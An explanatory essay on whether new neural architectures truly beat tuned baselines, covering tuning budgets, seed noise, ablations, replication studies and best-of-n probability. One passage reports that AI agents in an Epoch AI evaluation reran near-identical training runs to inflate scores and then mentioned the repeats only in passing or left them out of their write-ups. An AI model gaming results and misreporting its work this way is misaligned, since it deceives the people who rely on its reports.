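# Do new neural architectures beat tuned baselines? How to test claimed gains, including those outsiders cannot rerun

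## What it means to beat a tuned baseline

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against. Papers that introduce a neural architecture, an arrangement of a network's layers and connections, usually include a table in which the new design scores higher than several baselines. This table is good evidence for the design only if the baselines scored about as well as they could have. A baseline is tuned if someone has searched for good settings for it with about as much effort as went into the new method. Many published gains have shrunk or vanished when later researchers compared the new design with a tuned baseline.

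Suppose a bank has a table of 10,000 past loan applications. Each row describes one applicant, with columns for income, age, debts and so on, and a last column that records whether the applicant repaid. A team designs a new neural network to predict the last column from the others. On 2,000 applications that the team set aside for testing, the network is right 86% of the time and an older method that combines decision trees is right 84% of the time, a difference of 40 applicants. The team concludes that its architecture is better.

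The new architecture may be the reason the network scored higher, but the same two numbers could have come about in at least five other ways. The team may have tried 200 versions of the network and run the trees once, at the software's default settings. It may have tried several tables and reported the one that suited the network, perhaps without thinking of this as a choice. The network may have had a lucky run, since training involves random choices and a second run might give 84.5%. The network may have had far more computation, say a day on a graphics processor against one minute for the trees. Or the team may have changed something besides the architecture. If it also wrote a better routine for filling in missing incomes, the trees might have gained just as much from it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) counted data preparation and extensive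 tuning among the ordinary sources of progress in a field whose papers tend to emphasize complex models.

### The vocabulary of a comparison

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training data. The team compares versions of the model on the validation data and keeps the best. It then computes the final score on the test data, which it should not use to make any choices. The bank's table might split into 6,000 training rows, 2,000 validation rows and 2,000 test rows. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole tradition as one simple trick, in which researchers may do whatever they like with the training set and then rank the models on the test set.

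Training adjusts a model's parameters, which in a network are the strengths of its connections. Hyperparameters are the settings that someone chooses before training begins, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Tuning means training the model under many combinations of hyperparameters and keeping the combination that does best on the validation data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, give this a compact notation. Let A(λ, D) be the accuracy, on data D, of a model trained with hyperparameters λ. From T candidates, tuning picks

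λ* = the candidate with the highest A(λ, D_val),

and the paper then reports A(λ*, D_test). The number T is one measure of the tuning budget; computing time is another. In the same notation, the gain that the bank team reports is

A_new(λ*_new, D_test) − A_old(λ*_old, D_test).

Each term depends on its own search. If T was 200 for the network and 1 for the trees, the difference between the terms reflects the unequal searches as well as the methods.

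The seed is the number software starts from when it generates random choices. In a neural network, it sets the initial connection strengths and the order of the training rows, so changing the seed changes the score somewhat. The spread of scores over many seeds is the method's noise floor. If a new architecture leads the baseline in one run by less than that spread, the lead is weak evidence that the architecture is better.

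A decision tree is a series of questions about the columns, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000 and, if so, whether their debts are below 5,000. Each applicant ends at one tip of the tree, where the prediction is the typical outcome for the training applicants who ended there. A single tree predicts crudely, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Suppose the task is to predict house prices, and the method starts from the average of 200,000. A house that sold for 230,000 then has an error of 30,000. The next tree is trained to predict such errors from the columns, and the method adds only a fraction of its output, say a tenth. If the tree was right about this house, an error of 27,000 remains for the following tree. The update is F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x), where h_m is the new tree and η is the fraction.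 XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common versions. The number of trees, their depth and η are all hyperparameters, so this older method also has a lot to tune.

The simplest neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The Transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models, adds attention, an operation that lets the model use information from other positions in a sequence when it processes a word. Transformers for tabular data apply attention across columns instead.

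### Three questions

A rerun checks whether the team's code produces the reported number when someone runs it again. It catches missing files, typing errors and undocumented steps. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, calls this kind of success "reproducibility" and uses "replicability" for results that another team obtains with a different experimental setup.

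Finding out whether the advantage survives a fair comparison requires a replication, in which someone tests the same claim with independent choices of code, data or protocol. A rerun is not enough because it repeats every choice made in the original experiment, including the unfair ones. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fair comparison gives every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which may mean using quite different hyperparameters for each.

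A fair comparison must equalise more than tuning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines networks that approximate solutions to the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional solvers. Some papers time their network against the highly accurate solver that generated its training data. But a conventional solver can also run on a coarser grid, which makes it faster and less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim point out that if accuracy may differ, one could even "show" that a method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. They therefore require equal accuracy or equal running time.

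To find out whether the architecture causes the advantage, someone has to run an ablation, which compares the system with and without the new component while holding everything else fixed.

The bank's network shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a critic reruns the code with the original seed and again gets 86% for the network and 84% for the trees. If the critic then gives the trees 200 configurations too and they reach 86.1%, the original result has been reproduced but the network's advantage has disappeared. If the tuned trees reach only 84.5%, the network keeps most of its lead. Suppose the critic then removes the new layer, leaves in the routine for missing incomes, and still gets 86%. The bank has a better system, but the new layer didn't contribute to the improvement. Missing code can also make the original number impossible to reproduce, even though another team that rebuilds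 the network from scratch finds a real advantage.

Someone deciding whether to install a system needs only a fair comparison of complete systems, but a researcher deciding which idea to build on needs to know what caused any gain. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) draws this distinction for the technical reports that accompany new language models, and finds that they serve people choosing a system better than researchers. In a sample of 40 reports, 28 presented some part of the architecture or training as new, making 73 such claims in total. Only 19 of these claims came with a controlled test of the new part. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 came with no comparison. The exact counts deserve some caution because language models classified the claims, though a script checked their quotations. Türkoğlu also notes that an untested claim may still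 be true.

### Why weak baselines arise without dishonesty

A baseline is weak when its reported score is well below what the method can reach. Baselines mostly end up weak without anyone handicapping them on purpose.

Authors know their own method best, and *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can skew comparisons without any dishonesty. When the new method gives a strikingly bad result, its authors look for a bug. When a competing method does, they are likely to accept the result and move on, so the new method gets more debugging. In the paper's survey, new methods won 94.7% of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but 64.3% in later papers by people with no stake in either method. The newer methods were therefore still better on average, but by less than their inventors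 thought.

Researchers also fit a new algorithm to the datasets they use while developing it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) calls this probably the most subtle problem. By the final comparison, the researchers have spent months adjusting the new method to those datasets and perhaps an afternoon adjusting the baseline.

Researchers may also lack the knowledge to choose the right baseline. McGreivy and Hakim judged that most claims of better performance in their field relied on weak baselines, and they partly blame machine-learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical methods. They add that even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation.

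Publication incentives also discourage the work that would produce strong baselines. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual null hypothesis of a methods paper as the claim that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on the relevant problems. A paper that fails to reject this hypothesis reports a negative result and has little hope of being published. Reviewers are supposed to judge significance and originality, but those are harder to gauge than a higher score. *Position* also notes that researchers who carefully reimplement old methods could have proposed a new one instead, with a much better chance of acceptance.

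Selective publication weakens published baselines even if every author is honest. If ten teams each build a new network and none is truly better than tree-based models, the teams that happened to tune the trees well will see no gain and drop the project. Readers will see only the results of teams that tuned the trees badly and therefore found a gain. A similar bias arises within a single project, because a team keeps working on its network while it is behind but has no pressing reason to keep tuning the trees once the network is ahead.

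McGreivy and Hakim observed the selective reporting, though not the motives behind it. They took 76 articles claiming that a network was faster or needed less computation than a conventional solver, and 60 articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers. In the first group, 80% of articles gave the comparison in the abstract, compared with 8% in the second. Only 12% of the second group gave it anywhere in the article. McGreivy and Hakim concede that other factors, which they could not identify, could contribute. Conferences have begun to respond. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, now lets authors submit a paper under the heading "Negative Results".

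Finally, researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, because running a competitor's method takes time and is sometimes impossible. In Türkoğlu's sample, 22 of the 40 reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reran the competing models under one setup. A copied score has the same weaknesses as the original but appears without the caveats. This happened recently with The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations. Its creators published scores for several networks as illustrations, with little or no tuning and a limit of 12 hours per training run, and later papers used those scores as benchmarks to beat. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, took one family of those networks, kept the 12-hour limit, gave the network less input than the original had, and tried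 a few dozen configurations per dataset. The error fell below the published figures for that family on 15 of 17 tasks, on several of them by more than a factor of ten. They trained each chosen configuration only once, so the smallest improvements may be noise, but the tenfold ones are not. A later paper may therefore have beaten the published figures only because those baselines were poorly tuned.

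The habit is widespread in at least one field. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or citation links. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% reported at least one method with a score significantly below one that an earlier paper had recorded for the same method on the same dataset. Some of these mismatches will reflect different test protocols that the automatic extraction failed to separate. The rate was lower for a family of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can look up the best score. This suggests that much of the problem comes from researchers not knowing about the higher scores.

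AI agents have no careers to advance, but their papers can also have weak baselines. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines such papers and reports that many compare mainly against older or easier methods and miss the closest recent work.

### What is at stake

The first harm is to research. A student may spend a year refining a layer that never contributed anything. Other groups never hear of the failures, so they try the same ideas and pay for the computing again. Karl and colleagues liken the field to a learning algorithm that receives no negative feedback. Lipton and Steinhardt make a related complaint about a series of language-model improvements that turned out to come from tuning. They argue that the details of the tuning would have been more useful than the architectures were.

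Practitioners also rely on this literature to choose a method. If the bank replaces its trees with the network, it may need new hardware and slower training to gain two points that a week of tuning the trees would have given it.

Comparisons with baselines also influence what people outside the field believe about AI and where they invest. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 test of speech recognition by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the most advanced AI failed to beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long slump in interest and funding. Today the results are mostly favourable, and Hardt observes that technology executives present their company's score on a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge to shareholders. Shareholders cannot rerun the model, and for many of the leading systems,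 neither can outside researchers.

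## How often claimed gains have survived a fair comparison

Outsiders can rerun a good portion of published architectures, and between 2017 and 2024 researchers in five areas did so for batches of claims. Their results help estimate the base rate, the share of claimed gains that held up in a fair comparison with a tuned baseline. Anyone judging a new claim can use this rate as a starting estimate before testing it.

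### Five replications, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 the standard network for predicting text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Two newer designs had better published scores. The recurrent highway network passes its memory through several layers at each word, and NAS was the winner of an automated search over thousands of candidates. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three with the same automatic tool, which tried about 1,500 configurations for a single model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. On a small standard corpus called Penn Treebank, the published figures had been 64.0 for NAS, 65.4 for the highway network and 69.0 for the best LSTM of 2016. With equal tuning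 and equal size, the LSTM moved from last to first, scoring 58.3 against 59.7 for NAS and 62.2 for the highway network. Its lead over each was larger than 1.0, a gap that Melis and colleagues estimated to be more than noise. The LSTM also won on a second corpus and tied with the highway network on a third.

The LSTM gained far more from the new search than the highway network did. Melis and colleagues think this is most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. Borrowing settings from another corpus also made results worse: on the second corpus, one LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for that corpus (lower is better). Earlier papers had mostly used borrowed settings.

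A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Most variants change the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven versions on nearly the same network, trying 100 random configurations of each on each of four datasets. They then retrained the best configuration 50 times with different seeds. The score was a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original GAN in its usual form, and showed that a worse variant with a large tuning budget can overtake a better one with a small one.

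Their own figures support a milder conclusion, that some of the gains were real but depended on the dataset. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, averaged at least as well as the original on each of the four datasets, and on photographs of faces it scored 41.3 against 55.0 (lower is better). A modified version of it reached 30.0 on the faces but did much worse than the original on handwritten digits, 20.3 against 6.8. The Wasserstein GAN's good settings also carried over poorly from one dataset to another, so someone with little computing time for tuning might never see its advantage.

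Claimed gains held up less well for recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 relevant papers proposing neural methods in four conference series from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce 7 with reasonable effort. They then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar histories liked, trying 35 configurations of each. In 6 of the 7 cases, these simple methods often beat the neural one.

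The causes differed from paper to paper. One paper did not explain how it had tuned its baselines, and on one of its datasets, recommending the same popular items to everybody worked better than the network. Another took its neural baselines' settings from papers on other datasets and used the test data to choose when to stop training. A third had released its own split of a film-ratings dataset, on which its network found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method. The popularity of films in that test set looked nothing like a random draw. The paper had described random splits, and on those the network did slightly worse than a list of popular films. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simplest baselines by 10% to 20%. It beat a linear model from 2011, which the replicators tuned themselves, by at most 5%, and that lead vanished on the ranking measure for which they had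 tuned the linear model.

An extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covered 26 papers, 12 of which were reproducible. Older non-neural methods could outperform 11 of the 12, and the remaining one was clearly ahead on only one dataset. The other 14 papers remain untested, so whether their gains would hold up is unknown.

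Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which lets a shop, for example, find products that resemble a photograph. Papers in this field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on the same network, with 50 rounds of tuning and ten final runs for each method. They measured how often the image closest to a query showed the right class, combining four trained copies of each network. On birds, a method from 2006 was right 68.1% of the time, and no later method did better. The best later method beat it by three to four points on cars (85.5% to 81.8%) and products (76.2% to 73.1%), well outside the margins of error.

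Several things had inflated the published gains. One widely cited paper used a stronger underlying network than its competitors had. Most papers had no validation data and reported the best test score reached during training. Many also kept copying very low baseline scores, some of which seem to come from one 2016 implementation that used a tiny fraction of the available image pairs and set one hyperparameter about ten times too high.

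The largest of the five studies is McGreivy and Hakim's review of fluid-flow solvers. They found 82 articles that compared a network's speed with a conventional solver's. The network was faster in 76, slower in 4, and had mixed or similar results in 2. Giving the articles the benefit of the doubt, they judged that 60 of the 76 claimed wins used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and 2 were doubtful. Before publishing, they emailed the researchers concerned. They received 15 replies, 6 of them disagreeing with the verdicts, and changed 6 of the 76 entries as a result.

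A claim with a weak baseline may still be true, so McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles on simple problems, with better conventional solvers. The network lost in seven of them. In one, a network reported to be twelve times faster than the solver proved at least 35 times slower. In the other three, the network kept a much smaller lead. Two reported thousandfold speedups fell to sevenfold, and in at least one of these the network ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor. In the third, the network had needed four to eight times less resolution than the solver, and that advantage fell to two to four times.

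### A count across fields

These results are old, and each concerns one field. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that the same weakness has appeared in newer work, including claims about reinforcement learning for language models. A sample from many fields is more useful for estimating a base rate, and one appeared in October 2026.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. They then asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a baseline for each task. The baseline had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained networks. Many of the resulting programs used gradient-boosted trees. The measure of a baseline's strength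 was

(S_baseline − S_trivial) / (S_deep − S_trivial),

where S is a score and the trivial predictor might always give the most common answer. Take the bank from the previous section and suppose that predicting "repaid" for everybody is right 80% of the time. If the new network reaches 86% and the trees 84.5%, the trees' strength is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The median strength over the 36 tasks was 0.955. The baseline equalled or beat the published method on 12 tasks and trailed it on the other 24, often narrowly. On six tasks, the baseline recovered less than half of the gain. All six used raw sequences, chemical structure strings or atomic coordinates, but the baselines did well on some other tasks with the same kinds of input.

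The figure of 12 in 36 could be too high or too low. More effort might have produced stronger baselines. On a separate set of nine tasks, five hours of repeated attempts raised average baseline strength from 0.88 to 0.96, though with so few tasks the difference was not statistically significant. But the AI model usually had access to the published score, and it may have been trained on the papers or their data. Ellington and colleagues also compared against reported scores and did not rerun the deep networks. Even if the 36 papers were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be about 20% to 50%. The sample was not quite random, since all 36 papers had public data.

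Ellington and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which simple methods were competitive with more complex ones, including on tabular data and long-term forecasts. One of these, from 2025, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them large pretrained ones, that predict how altering a cell's genes changes the activity of its other genes. None of the seven outperformed simple baselines.

### Reasons to distrust the replications

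Replicators rarely choose their field at random, and the bias in their counts comes mostly from that choice. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began with recommender systems after other researchers had already found weak baselines there and in neighbouring areas. A count from such a field will overstate how often claims fail elsewhere. Within the field, they went through entire conference proceedings to avoid picking easy targets. McGreivy and Hakim left out the type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers, although including it would have added many more failures.

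A replicator can also handicap the new method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an unfair comparison can make a good method look weak. Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on 32 images at a time, and a 2019 method called FastAP ranked near the bottom. When they repeated the bird experiment with 256 images at a time, FastAP caught up with the rest. On their third corpus, Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as many passes as the highway network's inventors had, and did not quite match the published score. They also concede that their setup might somehow favour LSTMs. Lucic and colleagues used one modest network throughout and say that larger networks might separate the variants more. Such handicaps are less of a concern in the recommender studies, which nearly always ran the neural methods with their inventors' own settings and data.

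Publication probably adds a third bias. A replication attracts more attention when the new method fails to beat the baseline, and a team that retunes the baseline and finds the original claim roughly right has little to write about. Published replications are therefore likely to show claimed gains failing more often than they do across all replications, though nobody knows how many confirmations researchers have left unpublished.

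### Architectures that lasted

The Transformer is the clearest example of a claimed gain that has held up. Stoltz and colleagues describe it as almost universal in current large language models. This wide use may be better evidence than a controlled comparison, because companies with a great deal of money at stake have had strong reasons to find something better for nine years and have mostly kept the Transformer. It appeared in the same year as the study by Melis and colleagues. A reader of that study could reasonably have concluded that new language architectures mostly seemed to beat the LSTM because the comparisons were poorly tuned, but that would have been wrong about the Transformer, the most important of them.

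The LSTM's gains have also survived, since the twenty-year-old design beat its newer rivals once it was tuned as carefully as they were. The gains from the deep image networks used in metric learning have survived as well. Musgrave and colleagues credit these networks with dramatic improvements in nearly every part of computer vision, but they found little improvement from the loss functions that later papers added.

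An architecture's success in one domain doesn't show that it will succeed in another. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues acknowledge that Transformers have brought real progress in some kinds of document search, but not in the recommendation task they studied. For graph data, Ritzert counted which type of model holds the best published score on each dataset. In October 2026, Transformers adapted to graphs led on 39.1% of datasets and the older type of graph network led on 47.2%, a balance that had barely changed in two years.

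### What base rate follows

One of 12 recommenders clearly beat the older methods, 3 of 10 fluid solvers kept a lead, and 24 of 36 methods from scientific journals stayed ahead of a quickly built baseline. These counts cannot simply be averaged, because the first two come from fields that replicators had reason to suspect, and the third comes from a broader sample with a less demanding test. A survey mentioned earlier, of bioinformatics papers by people with no stake in either method, found that the new method did better in 64.3% of comparisons. That is close to 24 of 36 (67%), but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two studies measure different things.

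In a field that nobody has audited, a defensible starting estimate is that a new method claimed to be better has about a two in three chance of being better at all. That estimate is more likely too high than too low, because neither of those tests guaranteed the older method a full search. Where audits have already found copied or untuned baselines, the estimate should drop to one in three or less. Both figures are too rough to settle an individual claim.

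The evidence on the size of gains is much stronger. In nearly every field here, most of the gains that survived were considerably smaller than published, so anyone judging a claim should expect the gain to shrink even if it is real.

A large gain is reassuring only if it exceeds what a bad baseline in that field could produce. Melis and colleagues recall that when neural language models first replaced their predecessors, the improvements were too big for careless tuning to have hidden or produced them. McGreivy and Hakim, however, found that the most impressive speedups tended to come from articles with weak baselines. Both can be right, because a bad baseline can distort results more in some fields than in others. Poor tuning had worsened the LSTM's perplexity by about 10 points, whereas in nine of the ten fluid-flow reruns the better solver was at least 100 times faster than the one in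 the article.

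## Giving both methods the same tuning effort

Some elementary probability shows how large a gain unequal tuning can produce on its own.

### What extra trials are worth

Suppose that random configurations of a method score 84% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A researcher who tries one configuration can expect 84%. A researcher who tries n configurations keeps the best, and the best of n is below a given score only if all n are. If F(x) is the share of configurations that score at most x, then

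P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

The average of this distribution is μ + c_n·σ, where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation and c_n depends only on the number of trials:

| Trials (n) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean (c_n) | 0 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.75 | 3.24 |

If the two methods were equally good with this spread, but the bank's network had 200 trials and the trees had one, the network would lead by 2.75 points on average, more than the 2 points in the example. The first few trials matter most. Going from 1 trial to 10 adds about 1.5 points, while going from 100 to 200 adds only a quarter of a point. The two tuning budgets therefore don't have to match exactly, and a baseline with 100 trials is at only a small disadvantage against a new method with 200.

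Real searches often gain less than this. Scores have a ceiling, and a method's developers chose its default settings to work reasonably well on many datasets, so the defaults are not a random draw. In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) tuned XGBoost on a dataset about people's incomes. Accuracy reached 87.1% after 15 minutes and 165 configurations, and 87.2% after six hours and 3,500 configurations. The normal curve shows how much unequal search can matter, but the actual effect depends on the method and the dataset.

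### Real improvement and lucky scores

A search finds lucky configurations as well as good ones. A configuration's validation score depends partly on its quality and partly on chance, which comes from the seed and from which rows are in the validation data. With 2,000 validation rows and an accuracy near 85%, the sampling of rows alone gives the score a standard error of about 0.8 points (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000). Configurations scored on the same rows share much of this error, so it distorts their ranking less than it distorts their individual scores.

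Let σ_q be the standard deviation of real quality across configurations, and σ_e the standard deviation of the luck that they do not share. If both are normal, the configuration with the best validation score is really better than average by

c_n · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

If σ_q = 0.8 and σ_e = 0.6, validation scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, as before. The best of 100 configurations will score about 2.5 points above average on the validation data. About 1.6 of those points are real and will carry over to the test data, while the other 0.9 are luck.

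The 1.6 points are worth having, but they are evidence for the new architecture only if the trees had the same search.

If a team picks whichever of the 100 configurations has the highest test score, its published result includes the 0.9 points that came from luck. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers made a similar mistake. Gorishniy and colleagues chose every configuration on validation data, then trained the winner 15 times with different seeds and reported the average test score, so no single lucky seed could determine the result. Bespoke Labs, a company that tests AI agents on 24-hour tasks, lets an agent submit any number of times and shows it a validation score each time, but never the hidden test score. If the agent has only fitted the validation data, its gains will not appear in the test score.

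Choosing a configuration using only validation data does not guarantee a good choice. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, used a single validation set for each test set to save computing time. They warn that a search can overfit one validation set more easily than it can overfit in cross-validation, which averages the score over several ways of dividing the data. This matters a good deal on a small table, where each extra trial is another chance to find a configuration that happens to suit a few hundred rows.

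When the configurations barely differ, nearly all of the apparent gain is luck. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, saw this in autumn 2026 when it tested whether AI agents could do machine-learning research from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their target was to match SDPO, a published technique that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Both agents struggled and resorted to repeating near-identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

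Owen and Bye excluded these gains. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and left out the part of the gain that came from repeats, Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement.

A human researcher who makes ten trivial changes and reports the best of the ten runs has done much the same thing, perhaps without realising it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing each method's configuration first, then doing the same number of new runs for each and reporting the average.

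### Showing the result at every budget

A paper that reports only the best score after 100 trials leaves readers guessing what 10 would have given. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to work this out from the trials a team has already run. Sort the N validation scores from lowest to highest, v_1 to v_N. The estimated best of n trials is

Σ v_i · [(i/N)^n − ((i−1)/N)^n], summed over i from 1 to N.

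The term in brackets is the probability that v_i is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. This is the earlier formula with the observed scores in place of the normal curve.

Suppose five trials scored 82, 83, 84, 85 and 86. For n = 1 the estimate is their average, 84. For n = 2 the five brackets are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 84.8. This is slightly too low because the formula can draw the same trial twice. The average best over the ten possible pairs of different trials is 85.0. The error grows as n approaches N. For n = 5 the formula gives 85.6, although the best trial scored 86. The formula also requires independent trials, so it suits random search better than methods that use early results to decide what to try next. Because it uses validation scores, the estimate also includes any luck in those scores.

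Plotting the estimates as a curve for each method shows whether the winner depends on the budget. Suppose a network's configurations average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and trees average 83% with a standard deviation of 1. The trees lead 84.5% to 83.1% with 10 trials each, and 85.5% to 85.0% with 100. With 1,000, the network leads 86.5% to 86.2%. A paper could tune both methods equally and truthfully report either winner, so it needs to state the budget with the result.

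### Choosing the baselines and the search

For a new tabular network, the obvious baseline is gradient-boosted trees, but testing against one version of them may not be enough. Gorishniy and colleagues compared their new FT-Transformer, an adaptation of the Transformer to tables, with two versions at their default settings. On California house prices, the FT-Transformer had an error of 0.454, which was lower than XGBoost's 0.462 but higher than CatBoost's 0.428. A team that tested only XGBoost could have claimed a win over boosted trees, even though CatBoost, which is also free, had a smaller error than the network. These figures are for ensembles, which average the predictions of several trained models. Boosted trees already combine many models, so Gorishniy and colleagues thought it fairer to compare them with groups of five networks than with single networks.

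The comparison also needs the simplest network that could do the job. If a tuned MLP does as well as the new design, the added complexity hasn't improved performance. Gorishniy and colleagues call the MLP a good sanity check and add a second simple network, a ResNet, in which shortcuts carry each layer's input past it to the next layer. They found that earlier papers had often left out the ResNet.

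The range of settings searched can matter as much as the number of trials, because a search cannot find a setting outside its range. A baseline can therefore remain weak even after a thousand trials. When Holzmüller and colleagues looked for better default settings for tree-based models, they searched beyond the ranges used in earlier papers. Their CatBoost defaults used deeper trees than those ranges allowed, and one of their XGBoost settings also fell outside its usual range. It is safest to take each method's ranges from people who know it well, fix them before looking at any test scores, and widen a range if the best value lies at its edge.

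Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, took the tuning ranges for CatBoost and the neural network TabNet from the inventors' recommendations, and those for XGBoost from common practice. They also intended to tune NODE, a network that imitates an ensemble of decision trees, but its code kept running out of memory or time, so they used its default settings. NODE lost to their own network on 19 of the 21 datasets where it finished, but this result is a poor guide to how a tuned NODE would have done.

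Most searches choose configurations in one of two ways. Random search draws each one independently from the allowed ranges. Bayesian search uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, so it wastes fewer trials on settings that resemble earlier failures. Gorishniy and colleagues used a Bayesian tool, citing a competition in which such methods had beaten random search. By default, the tool draws its first ten configurations at random before using results to guide the search. Holzmüller and colleagues used 50 steps of random search, which is easier to audit and works with the estimator from *Show Your Work*, but may leave a method with many interacting settings below its best performance. Either can be fair, provided that the new method doesn't get Bayesian search while the baseline gets random search.

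Equal effort can mean equal trials or equal computing time, and these differ greatly when one method trains faster. On the California data, 100 trials took XGBoost under an hour and the FT-Transformer about four hours. Matching on time reflects the computing time a user would need. But Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, object that XGBoost is a widely used and highly optimised library, while a new network often comes as unpolished research code that later engineering could speed up. They gave each method the same number of search steps and looked at how many it needed before its score levelled off. On the one dataset they show, XGBoost needed fewer than the networks. They admit that its default settings may simply have been better, since they may come from experience with more datasets. Neither trials nor computing time would include any earlier tuning behind those defaults.

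The choice between the two measures of effort doesn't matter when both give the same winner. Gorishniy and colleagues checked this on three datasets, with time limits from 15 minutes to six hours. At both the shortest and longest limits, XGBoost beat the FT-Transformer on two datasets and lost on the third. The first 15 minutes allowed only two to six FT-Transformer configurations per dataset, but the model's score was already close to its final value.

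Readers can judge whether both methods were tuned equally only if the paper reports how much computing went into tuning each one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reported this for an experiment in which an AI agent chose the mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, after a search that used 11,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The company had used over 200,000 such hours on comparisons and experiments for the baseline, a mixture built by people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the company's hours went to evaluating other datasets and the agent could build on what the company had learned, but a neglected baseline can't explain the gain.

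Agents may also make it harder to excuse a poorly tuned baseline. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model efficiently and found them very good at hyperparameter searches but poor at coming up with new ideas. Tuning a baseline requires only the first ability.

### How tuning changed the verdict on tables

By 2021 several papers had introduced neural networks designed for tables and claimed that these networks beat gradient-boosted trees. The papers used different datasets and, according to Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, often did not tune the methods equally. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tuned four of the networks and XGBoost, using 1,000 steps of Bayesian search for each method on each of 11 datasets. Nine of the datasets came from the papers that had introduced three of the networks, three from each. The other two had not been used in any of those papers.

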